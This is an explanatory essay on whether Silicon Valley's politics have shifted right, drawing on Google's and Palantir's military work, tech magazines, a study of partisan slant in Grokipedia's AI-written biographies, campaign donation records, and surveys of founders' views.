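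### Military work after Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to build software that interprets drone images. Jasmine Sun told the Washington Examiner that many tech workers signed a pledge never to build AI for the American military. Google chose not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out four kinds of AI work, which Jewish World Review lists as weapons, surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights.

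Google removed that list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change. In passages quoted by Data Center Dynamics, they wrote that the technology had evolved rapidly, that countries were competing to lead in AI, and that "democracies should lead". They also thought companies in democratic countries needed to serve government and national security customers.

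Critics can say that Google dropped a moral commitment as soon as a Republican president made that convenient. Its defenders can reply that the world had changed since 2018, and that Hassabis and Manyika appealed to "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", language any Democratic secretary of state might have used. The timing supports the critics' account of why Google acted when it did, but it doesn't make the policy right-wing. Someone who supported Biden's effort to arm Ukraine would also want American companies to build good weapons. A company can also work for the military and still refuse particular uses of its technology, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

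Andreessen Horowitz runs a fund with a patriotic name, American Dynamism, for companies that it thinks serve the national interest in fields such as defence, aerospace, manufacturing and housing. In the profile *Boyle's War*, Meyer describes Katherine Boyle, who helped found the fund, as a former journalist fighting for the "memes, minds, and machines of the future".

Flags and factories are right-coded, but Biden also wanted to rebuild American industry. Sun thinks Biden's union-friendly approach helped push leading tech figures towards the Republicans. If so, they disagreed with Biden less about rebuilding industry than about union power, which is an ordinary economic dispute between left and right.

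*The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Alex Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska, presents patriotic work as a duty. In April 2026, Palantir posted a summary of the book, which Naked Capitalism (2026) compared to the manifesto of "an imperial death cult". The summary's first point is that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible", so its engineers must help defend the nation. The authors also complain that too many companies chase large profits from small problems, mainly in shopping and entertainment. The economist Arnold Kling, quoted in the Washington Examiner, thought this sounded like a professor in about 1985 "lamenting the students' crass materialism".

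Silicon Valley's debt to public support is a surprising premise for a right-wing book. Barbrook and Cameron cited the same support to argue against free-market ideology, while Karp cites it to argue for weapons. A libertarian would reject both conclusions. Karp's book is nationalist, but its attack on consumerism would appeal to many left-wing readers, and Karp, who called himself "progressive" after the 2026 midterms, can cite that attack in support of the label. Palantir's work for the immigration authorities is better evidence of a right-wing position than the book, although the company may just be serving a customer.

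### Pronatalism and embryo screening

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children. Musk, who often warns that low birth rates endanger civilisation, is its most famous supporter in tech. Pronatalist policies can be left-wing or right-wing, since some pronatalists might want generous child benefits and free nurseries, while others might want women to stay at home.

Some people who call for bigger families want them for particular populations. In a 2023 essay in Palladium, a San Francisco magazine, Adam Van Buskirk argues that the "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations of industrial society must "biologically assert themselves" if technological civilisation is to survive. Worry about one population's survival is much closer to the right than a general wish for bigger families. It also resembles the belief in racial or national struggle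 that critics first called social Darwinism.

In embryo screening, couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have the DNA of several embryos tested and then choose one to implant. Opponents associate the practice with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who is born. They often associate it with the tech right as well. Supporters reply that eugenicists used state power to stop people from having children, whereas screening leaves the decision to the parents.

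Embryo screening is right-coded in Silicon Valley, even though a large part of the American right objects to it. Social conservatives are among its firmest opponents. The Catholic Church condemns IVF, partly because clinics discard embryos that aren't chosen. A liberal who supports abortion rights can defend screening as another reproductive choice.

### Four small magazines

Some writers look for the Valley's new politics in its magazines. Jacobin's March 2026 report *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* describes a rising "right-wing intelligentsia" with plenty of money and a tech culture that has moved "decisively" to the right. *Jacobin* is a socialist magazine, so even business-friendly liberals are some distance to its right.

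The article begins at a happy hour for writers in a San Francisco printing house, where "left-liberals and rabid nationalists rub shoulders". The event featured two magazines, *Kernel* and *Asterisk*, neither of which is nationalist. Lara Translate's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther to the Right*, an automated digest of the article, places *Kernel* at the moderate end and finds the rightward drift strongest around *Palladium* and *Arena*. It associates *Palladium* with monarchy and eugenics, and *Arena* with American militarism.

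The magazines describe themselves differently, and their money comes from different places.

| Magazine | How it presents itself | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| *Palladium* | Non-partisan, about the future of governance | Readers, charitable grants and, in 2026, a family office called Pardon |
| *Arena* | Pro-America, pro-technology and pro-capitalism | Subscribers and backers such as Joe Lonsdale |
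| *Kernel* | Techno-optimism for "a better collective future" | Grants from the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Emergent Ventures and others |
| *Asterisk* | The Bay Area's "little magazine" | Donors, subscribers and a grant from Coefficient Giving |

*Arena* is the most openly partisan about business and country, though Reason's *Arena Magazine Is Embracing Capitalism and the Future* (2024) notes that it comes from Texas. Its editor, Maxwell Meyer, complained in the first issue that the mainstream media are "hell-bent on tearing down the future". The issue also defended supersonic flight against regulators and attacked the Federal Trade Commission's campaign to make companies collect less data. But one essay called phone addiction a public health problem, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, liked nearly everything in the issue except that essay.

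Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, recalls in *Making the Media Great Again* that *Arena* grew out of his talks with Meyer in early 2024 about how to "fight back" against the press. Meyer had edited the *Stanford Review*, according to *Max Meyer, Arena Magazine, and the Battle for Truth, Beauty & Progress*, an episode of Lonsdale's podcast. Peter Thiel co-founded that conservative student newspaper. By its seventh issue, *Arena* had thousands of subscribers and used more than 10,000 pounds of paper for a print run. If a copy weighs about a pound, that is roughly 10,000 copies, which is few for a magazine with such ambitions.

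*Palladium*, founded in 2018, is harder to place. It prints essays like Van Buskirk's, but it has also sent reporters to cover surveillance in Xinjiang and is a partner of the World Economic Forum, which the populist right detests. A March 2026 issue, "Noblesse Oblige," was about how philanthropists can shape science and culture. The theme is elitist because it assumes a few rich people will lead, but many liberal foundations assume the same. *Palladium* describes Pardon, which paid for that issue, as an investor in "culture-shaping enterprises" whose main business is publishing by email.

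*Kernel* comes from the left. Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai founded its publisher, Reboot, in 2020. In *take back the future!*, the opening essay of *Kernel*'s first issue, Sun called for a "progressive techno-optimism". She praised the Google employees who refused to work on Project Maven and argued that rejecting technology would leave it to "myopic megacorporations". She wanted more worker-owned companies and public money for research. Andreessen's manifesto later made "techno-optimism" a slogan for free markets, and Sun and Dai have since written that people now use the word "tragically not in the way that we meant".

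The magazine *Asterisk* grew out of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of that movement, recommended $730,000 to launch the magazine and still supports it. Many of *Asterisk*'s readers share the movement's worries about dangerous AI. *Asterisk* describes itself as the only magazine to have published both Aella, who writes about sex work, and Lyman Stone, a conservative demographer who wants higher birth rates.

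Funding and guest lists are poor guides to these magazines' politics. Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the libertarian economist Tyler Cowen, has supported the left-wing *Kernel*, and in a small city people who disagree often go to the same parties. The four magazines show that right-wing writers in tech now have places to publish and rich friends to help them. But the magazines are too small and too different from one another to show that the culture as a whole has moved "decisively".

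### Measuring the slant of Grokipedia

People also argue about whether AI products lean to the right. In October 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, which it presents as less biased than the volunteer-written Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), a careful study, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, 1,162 of them in February 2026 and 1,614 on 8 November, five days after the midterms.

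A classifier, a program that sorts text, estimated the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The "shift" is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive shift means that Grokipedia sounds more conservative.

For example, both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 against most abortions. Only Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that a supporter of conservatives wrote the sentence near 1 for Grokipedia's version and near 0 for Wikipedia's. Most sentences differ far less, and the score for DeWine's whole biography rose only from 0.056 to 0.182.

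In February, Grokipedia sounded more conservative than Wikipedia in 89% of Republicans' biographies and 53% of Democrats'. The average shift was also larger for Republicans than for Democrats, whose average was only 0.001. Results for the same people were almost identical in November. In a separate count that used no language model, phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were also more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats.

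This looks like favouritism towards one party, but Koch and Posztos found a better explanation in how the politicians voted. For 1,022 current and former members of Congress, they used a standard score based on recorded votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. On average,

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right. A Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left, and one at −0.3 hardly moves. Moderate Democrats move slightly to the right and the most liberal ones to the left, so the party's average shift is near zero. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, and that its lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology as Wikipedia's.

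The researchers' equation also tilts to the right, which they play down in their conclusion. A politician with a score of zero still moves 0.067 to the right, and the conservative in the example moves almost four times as far as the equally strong liberal. But the tilt doesn't extend to people in general. The average shift was just 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them of people outside American politics.

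They also checked whether Grokipedia favoured candidates Musk backed. His super PAC, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. These Republicans' biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be chance, and with so few politicians, the test can rule out only a large favour.

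The classifier measures how a text sounds, so it detects right-coding more directly than right-wing opinion. DeWine opposes abortion, so "pro-life advocate" describes him accurately, but it is also the phrase his supporters would choose. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. A model could do this without any instruction from Musk. Koch and Posztos could not tell whether other companies' models would do the same.

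## Donations, endorsements and votes from 2016 to 2026

Votes, donations and endorsements show party support more directly than hobbies or slogans do. Between 2016 and 2026, a few of the richest people in technology gave large sums to the Republicans, and some well-known venture investors switched their support to the party. Employees of the big companies kept giving mostly to Democrats. Voters in Santa Clara County moved right in 2024, but only as far as California as a whole did.

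American campaign law lets a few people outspend everybody else. An individual may give a candidate only $3,500 per election, according to Mesa's *The midterm billionaire war as America’s oligarchs pick sides* (2026). Since 2010, however, donors have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that may spend any amount on elections but may not give money to candidates.

### The richest Americans

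The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) compared *Forbes* lists of the richest Americans with donation records from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. In 2000, the 100 richest people covered about 0.25% of the cost of federal elections. In 2024 they covered about 7.5%, and more than 80% of their donations went to Republicans.

Trump raised 15 times as much from the 100 richest people in 2024 as he had in 2016, while Kamala Harris raised three times as much from them as Hillary Clinton had. These multiples don't show who received more. For example, if Trump had received $10 million in 2016 and Clinton $50 million, Trump and Harris would both have received $150 million in 2024. The 100 richest also change from year to year, so some of the increase may come from newcomers rather than people who changed their minds.

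The newspaper's figures for billionaires in technology and finance show a clearer reversal. These donors gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024, a swing of almost $700 million. Elon Musk spent $294 million in 2024, but even if the Republican lead includes all of it, the other donors still gave Republicans about $215 million more than Democrats. The figures also cover financiers such as Thomas Peterffy, who founded an electronic brokerage, so they can't show how far technology billionaires alone moved.

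Other counts of donations in the same election differ. NationofChange's *How 300 billionaires poured $3 billion into the 2024 elections* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* found billionaires gave Republicans five dollars for every dollar they gave Democrats, or 83% of the money that went to either party. Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, put the Republican share at 70% for the top 100 billionaire families. The counts cover different people, but all of them show a large majority of the money going to Republicans.

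Musk said in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving. But *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports that he had given at least $90 million towards the midterms by the end of June 2026. He gave far more in the autumn, including $158 million in September that a Republican super PAC used to support Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Mesa put his total at $446 million by 31 October, about 50% more than he spent in 2024.

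Mesa also reports an analysis of the 50 largest donors of the 2026 cycle, including organisations. Those aligned with Republicans gave $1.67 billion, about twice the $832 million given by those aligned with Democrats. Without Musk, the Republican-aligned donors gave about 1.5 times as much as the Democratic-aligned ones.

Many of the other big Republican donors have no connection to Silicon Valley. Miriam Adelson made her fortune in casinos. In the news agency AFP's ranking, printed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, only five of the 15 largest contributors were in tech. However, Brunet (2026) found in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* that the top 40 midterm donors have shifted towards Republicans since 2010, and that cryptocurrency donors have surged within the group while labour unions have disappeared from it.

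It isn't clear that billionaires as a whole moved further right between 2024 and 2026. Americans for Tax Fairness found that Republicans received 70% of billionaires' money in the 2024 elections and 79% in the 2026 cycle. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second covers only the 50 biggest-spending families and stops on 1 March 2026.

### Venture investors

Before the shift, venture investors leaned moderately Democratic. Wu, Symitsi and Bozos (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, used federal donation records from 2000 to 2021 to score investors and the chief executives they funded. A person's score is

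(Republican dollars − Democratic dollars) / (Republican dollars + Democratic dollars)

so it runs from −1 for someone who gives only to Democrats to +1 for someone who gives only to Republicans. Investors averaged −0.236 and chief executives −0.200. The researchers could match donations to only 7,142 of the 16,484 investors, and the Democratic lean was stronger when they left out the people without any.

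The score changes slowly when a donor switches parties because it uses the donor's whole history of giving. An investor who gave Democrats $90,000 over many years and then gave Republicans $10,000 would still score −0.8.

Endorsements show individual changes more clearly. Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Shaun Maguire of Sequoia Capital all supported Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024, according to *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024). Maguire announced a $300,000 donation and told Mathews that he had "lost lots of friends" over it. Semafor reports that Doug Leone, also of Sequoia, disowned Trump after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol but endorsed him again in 2024.

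These men did change the party they supported, but they became famous partly because they changed. Many others stayed with the Democrats. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, said he was giving $7 million to a committee supporting Harris. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Facebook, and the investor Ron Conway endorsed her. *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris* (McLymore, 2024) reports that more than 100 venture capitalists pledged to support her in a letter in August 2024. That is many more than the dozen or so prominent tech figures who declared for Trump, although signing a joint letter takes less money and nerve than endorsing a candidate publicly as a famous investor.

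Partners at some firms backed different candidates. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, but John O'Farrell, a general partner at their firm, pledged his support to Harris, according to Fortune (2024). Sequoia took no position as a firm and let its partners do as they liked.

Donations were also divided between the parties. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) totals the federal donations of dozens of prominent people from 2020 to 20 September 2024. The two largest donors were Democrats, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had each given more than $55 million. Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next. This ranking was soon out of date, because Musk had spent more than $75 million by the end of October, according to Semafor.

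Trump's backers in venture capital spent much less than Musk on helping him win. Claypool (2026), in *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, lists gifts to groups supporting Trump in 2024:

- Andreessen gave more than $5 million.
- Horowitz gave $2.5 million.
- Leone, Joe Lonsdale and Antonio Gracias gave $1 million each.
- Sacks gave $400,000 and hosted a fundraiser.

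Together they gave about $11 million, so Musk spent roughly 27 times as much as all six of them.

Andreessen and Horowitz's firm spent only about $2 million on the 2022 midterms. By 21 October 2026, the two men had spent more than $113 million in the 2026 election cycle, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, and $46.8 million to Fairshake, its cryptocurrency counterpart. Both committees back candidates from either party. Another $12 million went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. About 86% of their money went to the two industry committees and 11% to the openly pro-Trump one.

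### Founders

Claypool reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc. $25 million. By the end of July 2026, the couple had put $50 million into politics. MAGA Inc. raised more than $289 million in 2025, 96% of it from gifts of $1 million or more, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

Gifts like Brockman's are not evidence about ordinary founders. No published study seems to have used donation records to track founders as a group through the 2024 and 2026 elections.

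In *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (2025), Kovács and Sels matched a database of start-ups with voter registration files and identified the parties of 2,292 American founders. Of these, 68% were Democrats and 32% Republicans. By contrast, other research cited in the study implies that Republicans make up about 60% of the entrepreneurs who belong to either party nationally. Kovács and Sels think their sample is more Democratic because it consists mainly of growth-oriented start-ups, which cluster in coastal areas and tech hubs.

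Only about 8% of these founders had switched parties since 2015, which is normal for American voters. The researchers also found that founders tend to choose partners from their own party, and that only a quarter of the teams included both Democrats and Republicans. A founder could therefore easily think that everyone in the industry agrees.

The study leaves out many founders, however. It covers only companies with at least two founders, although 60% of the start-ups in the database had only one. It excludes people who belong to neither party, a serious omission in an industry with libertarian leanings, and it can't include immigrants without citizenship. The voter files date from July 2023, a year before Andreessen endorsed Trump, so the study can't show what founders did afterwards. Its results are still good evidence that founders were mostly Democrats before the 2024 campaign, and they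 agree with the 2017 founders' survey.

### Employees

In 2020, SpaceX employees gave seven times as much to Democrats as to Republicans, and Tesla employees gave nine times as much, according to Semafor. At Twitter, which Musk did not yet own, the ratio was 15 to one.

Two years later, The Information found a slight move to the right among employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, who gave conservatives a larger share of their midterm donations than in either of the two previous election cycles.

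This had little effect on the presidential race, even if it was the start of a trend. McLymore reported OpenSecrets' figures for September 2024, which cover employees, owners and their immediate families.

| Company | To Harris | To Trump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $2,160,000 | about $55,000 | nearly 40 to 1 |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | 33 to 1 |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | 20 to 1 |
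| Microsoft | $1,100,000 | $88,000 | 13 to 1 |
| Amazon | $1,000,000 | $116,000 | 9 to 1 |

Workers at Walmart, by contrast, gave the two candidates almost equal amounts. Although Musk backed Trump in 2024, staff at his companies X, Tesla and SpaceX again gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small sums.

The ratios are lower when the count includes other races. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Political Wire, reported that roughly four-fifths of the money that communications and electronics donors gave in the previous cycle went to Democrats. That is a ratio of about four to one, far below 40 to one. The share was similar at Google and Microsoft.

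Donors aren't typical employees. OpenSecrets' research director, Sarah Bryner, told McLymore that most of the money comes from corporate staff with income to spare, not from warehouse workers or cashiers. Federal records also list a donor's employer, so a Trump supporter at Google might prefer not to appear in them. That could make the staff look more uniformly Democratic than they are.

There is less evidence for 2026. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that political giving by OpenAI's employees differed from their boss's and resembled giving at Anthropic, a direct competitor. One company can't represent the whole industry, but the same gap between leaders and staff appeared in 2024.

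### Residents

Harris won Santa Clara County by 68% to 28%, but Riccardi reports that it had moved eight percentage points towards Trump since the previous election. That implies the Democratic lead fell from about 48 points to 40.

Santa Clara County moved to the right, but by the same amount as California as a whole. If the technology industry had driven the shift, the county would be expected to have moved further than the rest of the state. Dave Johnson, who runs the county's Republican Party, said it had gained some members, but few from the tech industry. Lenny Siegel, a liberal activist and former mayor of Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, thought the shift involved only "a handful of people who've gotten the attention".

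### The same election counted three ways

Whether technology donations in the 2024 election favored Democrats or Republicans depends on whether Musk's are included. Employees of the five companies in the table above and their families gave Harris about $5.96 million and Trump about $328,000, or 5% of the total. Adding Musk's $294 million raises the Republican share to 98%.

Counting donors gives a very different result. Nobody has published the number of donors at these companies, so this estimate assumes an average gift of $500 to each candidate. On that assumption, Harris had about 11,912 donors and Trump had about 656. Adding Musk brings the Republican side to 657, which is still 5% of the total. A different average would change the number of donors but not the percentage, as long as the average was the same for both candidates.

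| What one counts in 2024 | Democratic side | Republican side | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Santa Clara County | 68% | 28% | 28% |
| Donors at five companies, plus Musk | 11,912 | 657 | 5% |
| Dollars from the five companies | $5.96 million | $0.33 million | 5% |
| The same dollars, plus Musk's | $5.96 million | $294.3 million | 98% |

The comparison is rough because Musk's total runs to the end of the campaign and includes money for other Republicans, while the employees' figures stop in September and cover only the presidential race. It also overstates the Republican share by including the largest Republican donor but no large Democratic ones. Adding $55 million each for Hoffman and Moskovitz, amounts that cover four years of giving, still leaves the Republican share at about 72%.

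The same pattern appears among corporate leaders across the country. Steel, the Columbia law professor, estimated the ideology of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 companies from the candidates and causes they donated to. The share who were conservative fell from about half in 2001 to 35% by 2022, while the share who were liberal rose to 45%. The change came mostly from new people replacing those who left. Technology was one of the industries that moved considerably to the left.

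Steel later extended the data through 2024 to see whether converts such as Andreessen had reversed the trend. The movement to the left levelled off, but the average leader did not move back to the right. Steel's main analysis gives each person a single fixed ideology score, which would hide conversions, so he repeated it with scores that can change over time and got much the same result.

He then weighted donors by how much they gave. The average dollar from corporate leaders went to more conservative recipients than the average leader's ideology would suggest, and since about 2012 this money has gone to more conservative recipients than it did at the start of the century. His sample covers every industry and doesn't separate founders from other executives, so it can't isolate a shift in Silicon Valley. But it shows that leaders can become more liberal on average while the average dollar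 they give still goes to conservatives.

Dollar totals are the better measure of influence, because a campaign can buy more advertising with one gift of $25 million than with a thousand gifts of $500. Whether "Silicon Valley" has adopted right-wing politics is a question about culture, which is better measured by counting people, with Musk counted as one person regardless of how much he gave.

### Money that the records miss

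Some donors hide their names by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which passes the money to a super PAC. The super PAC discloses the nonprofit's name instead of the original donor's, as the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’* explains.

Hürriyet Daily News listed four of these nonprofits among the 15 biggest contributors of the 2026 cycle. The two Republican ones gave about $202 million and the two Democratic ones $199 million. Their donors are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from technology. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center told the Washington Examiner that anonymous contributions were moving towards Republicans for the first time in years. If he is right, the disclosed figures may understate the recent shift.

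Records of individual donations also leave out gifts that people make through companies. Mark Zuckerberg is missing from Fortune's charts because, as Brice and Rapp note, he gave through Facebook's roughly non-partisan political committee and not directly to candidates.

Federal party totals also exclude spending on state campaigns. Google co-founder Sergey Brin spent about $102 million in 2026 opposing Proposition 40, a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. It was one of the largest political expenditures by anyone in tech that year, and it went to neither party. Opposing a wealth tax is a right-wing position on economic policy, but a person can hold it and still vote for Democrats.

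### Gifts to winners and to both sides

Claypool lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tim Cook of Apple and Jeff Bezos of Amazon as donors of $1 million each to Trump's January 2025 inauguration. Technology companies and executives gave $35 million in all, and the cryptocurrency industry gave another $15 million. The inauguration raised $239 million, more than double the previous record, which Trump had set in 2017. These donations came after the election, so they can't have helped Trump win it.

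Claypool regards these gifts as attempts to win favour. They may also express sincere support, but donations made during the campaign, when the outcome was uncertain, are much stronger evidence of it. Bezos, for instance, gave no money to Trump's campaign. Counting inauguration donors as Trump supporters therefore makes the shift look much bigger than counting only campaign donors.

Other donors give to both sides. Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a super PAC for Trump in 2024 and then the same amount to one for Harris. He counts as a donor to both candidates, and the gifts cancel out in any calculation of his net support, so his endorsement of Trump is more informative than his donations.

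Calling all donations to industry super PACs right-wing would also confuse a company's business interests with its owners' party. The cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs gave most of their money to Fairshake, which supports friendly candidates from either party. An In These Times opinion article, *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, complains that the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on both Democrats and Republicans.

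### What people hide

Endorsements depend on what people feel safe saying. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who supported Harris, told Mathews that some people in tech may have "quietly supported" Trump in his earlier campaigns, when all the public statements favoured Democrats. If he is right, some of the new endorsements in 2024 came from people whose opinions had not changed. On the other side, one investor who favoured Harris was afraid to say so publicly in case Trump's supporters attacked the women who worked at the fund.

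Voters don't have this problem because the ballot is secret, but secrecy also prevents anyone from separating engineers' votes from everyone else's. A swing doesn't prove that anyone changed sides, either. Suppose 700 people in a town vote for the Democrat and 300 for the Republican. If 200 of the Democrat's voters stay home at the next election and everyone else votes as before, the Democratic lead falls from 40 percentage points to 25.

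## Three explanations of the shift: changed views, changed parties, or self-interest

An investor who supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump in 2024 may have become more conservative, may have kept the same opinions while the Democratic Party moved away from them, or may have decided that Trump would be better for business. Donation records look the same in all three cases. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what such people do when power changes hands, and the Democratic victories of November 2026 make it possible to check some of those predictions.

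### Changed views

According to the changed-views explanation, tech leaders held mostly liberal opinions until about 2020. Later events persuaded many of them that the left was wrong about important questions, so they switched parties.

In November 2023, Malhotra, a political scientist at Stanford, suggested several possible causes of the shift. Many tech leaders had spoken out against Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Some had resisted new definitions of merit and the emphasis on racial equity that followed George Floyd's murder. Many disliked the left's objections to unlimited free speech. Malhotra called this a conjecture and wrote, "I don't have survey evidence on this."

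If he is right, a founder asked the same questions in 2017 and today would answer them differently, even on subjects that don't affect their company. Founders should also keep their new opinions after a Republican defeat, since losing an election isn't a reason to change their minds about lockdowns.

Covid rules were a new subject, which weakens this explanation. A founder who opposed vaccine mandates in 2021 may have distrusted officials for twenty years without having to say so. Malhotra's own account suggests as much. He writes that tech elites have always seen themselves as countercultural rebels, and that they now rebel against the left because it dominates the culture. If so, they have the same temperament as before but a different target. One reader commented under the essay that many of the positions Malhotra listed were merely coded as right-wing in disputes among people on the left.

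Covid rules also affected business. Elon Musk fought county officials in 2020 to reopen Tesla's factory in Fremont, so his anger about lockdowns could have come from principle or from lost production.

Few of the founders Kovács and Sels studied had switched parties by July 2023, after the lockdowns and the protests. This is some evidence against mass conversion in those years. People can change their opinions long before they change their party registration, but if Covid or race had turned a large share of founders into Republicans, more of them should have switched by then.

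### Changed parties

According to the changed-parties explanation, founders have long held liberal views on most subjects but conservative views on regulation. Democratic leaders once tolerated their views on regulation but later stopped, so the party no longer suited founders whose own views had not changed.

This explanation predicts that founders would answer survey questions about the same way today as in 2017, although fewer would call themselves Democrats. It also predicts that those who left the Democratic Party would return if it became friendlier to their industry.

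The evidence for the founders' unusual mixture of views comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They drew a random sample of 8,499 people whom Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives. They ran small trial surveys on some of these people and then registered their predictions before contacting a separate group of 4,245 from the sample in the last week of February 2017. They received 691 replies (16%) and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most respondents were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital.

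In the same week, the researchers surveyed 1,152 campaign donors, including many from the top 1% of givers, and 1,636 members of the public, so they could compare founders with wealthy donors to both parties and with ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

Most of the founders sided with the Democrats. About 75% said they had supported Clinton in 2016, and 9% said they had supported Trump. On social issues, 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% favoured gun control and 79% regarded abortion as a matter of personal choice. They also favoured globalisation. 87% supported free trade agreements, and 56% wanted more immigration, 15 percentage points more than among Democrats in the general public.

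Their opinions about money were more surprising for such a rich group. Of those surveyed, 83% supported higher taxes on people who make more than $1 million a year, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 6% wanted the federal government to spend less on the poor. These answers are the best available evidence that founders were not social Darwinists, at least in 2017, because people who want universal health care don't believe that helping the unsuccessful does harm.

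But 82% of the founders wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, while most Democratic donors and voters wanted it to be harder. About 74% of the founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. On a combined measure of attitudes to regulation, founders were more conservative than the Republican public and close to Republican donors.

To check the mixture directly, the researchers asked people to choose among four positions, each combining a view on whether the government should regulate business tightly with a view on whether it should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes.

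| Group | Regulate and tax | Tax only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

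Of these groups, only founders had a majority that wanted to tax the rich but not regulate business, a combination neither party offered.

The survey has gaps. Founders whose companies had shut down were less likely to reply, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. It sampled founders and chief executives rather than venture investors, who made up most of Trump's prominent supporters in the Valley. The most common type of respondent ran a company with about 100 employees, and a company of that size has different interests from Meta or SpaceX.

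### Flowers, Uber and regulation

Founders who dislike regulation may just be protecting their companies. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half of the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Founders who were only defending their own industry should have been stricter with the florists, but 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most of the public, including 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, did not think the florists' practice was fair.

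The researchers also asked whether the government should regulate six industries more or less, three in technology (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three outside it (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale from 0 to 1, founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by 0.095 in the technology industries and 0.083 in the others. The difference between these two gaps is small enough to be due to chance.

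In March 2018 the researchers asked the same questions of undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% favored taxing the rich without tightly regulating business, compared with 39% of biology students. Most of these students had no company to protect, although they may have been thinking about their future careers. But the computer science students had similar views on unions to other Democrats. Employing people may therefore be what makes founders hostile to unions, while their liking for markets seems to develop before they start a company.

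These tests are good evidence that founders' opinions about markets are sincere. They don't show what a founder does when an opinion conflicts with the company's interests, and the researchers left that question to later work.

### Was tech ever fully Democratic?

In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025), the technology writer Nadia Asparouhova uses the survey to dispute the idea of a "rightward shift" altogether. She argues that tech was never fully aligned with the Democrats, even under Obama. Founders shared the party's social views and wanted higher taxes on the rich, but they disliked its rules for business. The public backlash of the 2010s brought this tension into the open.

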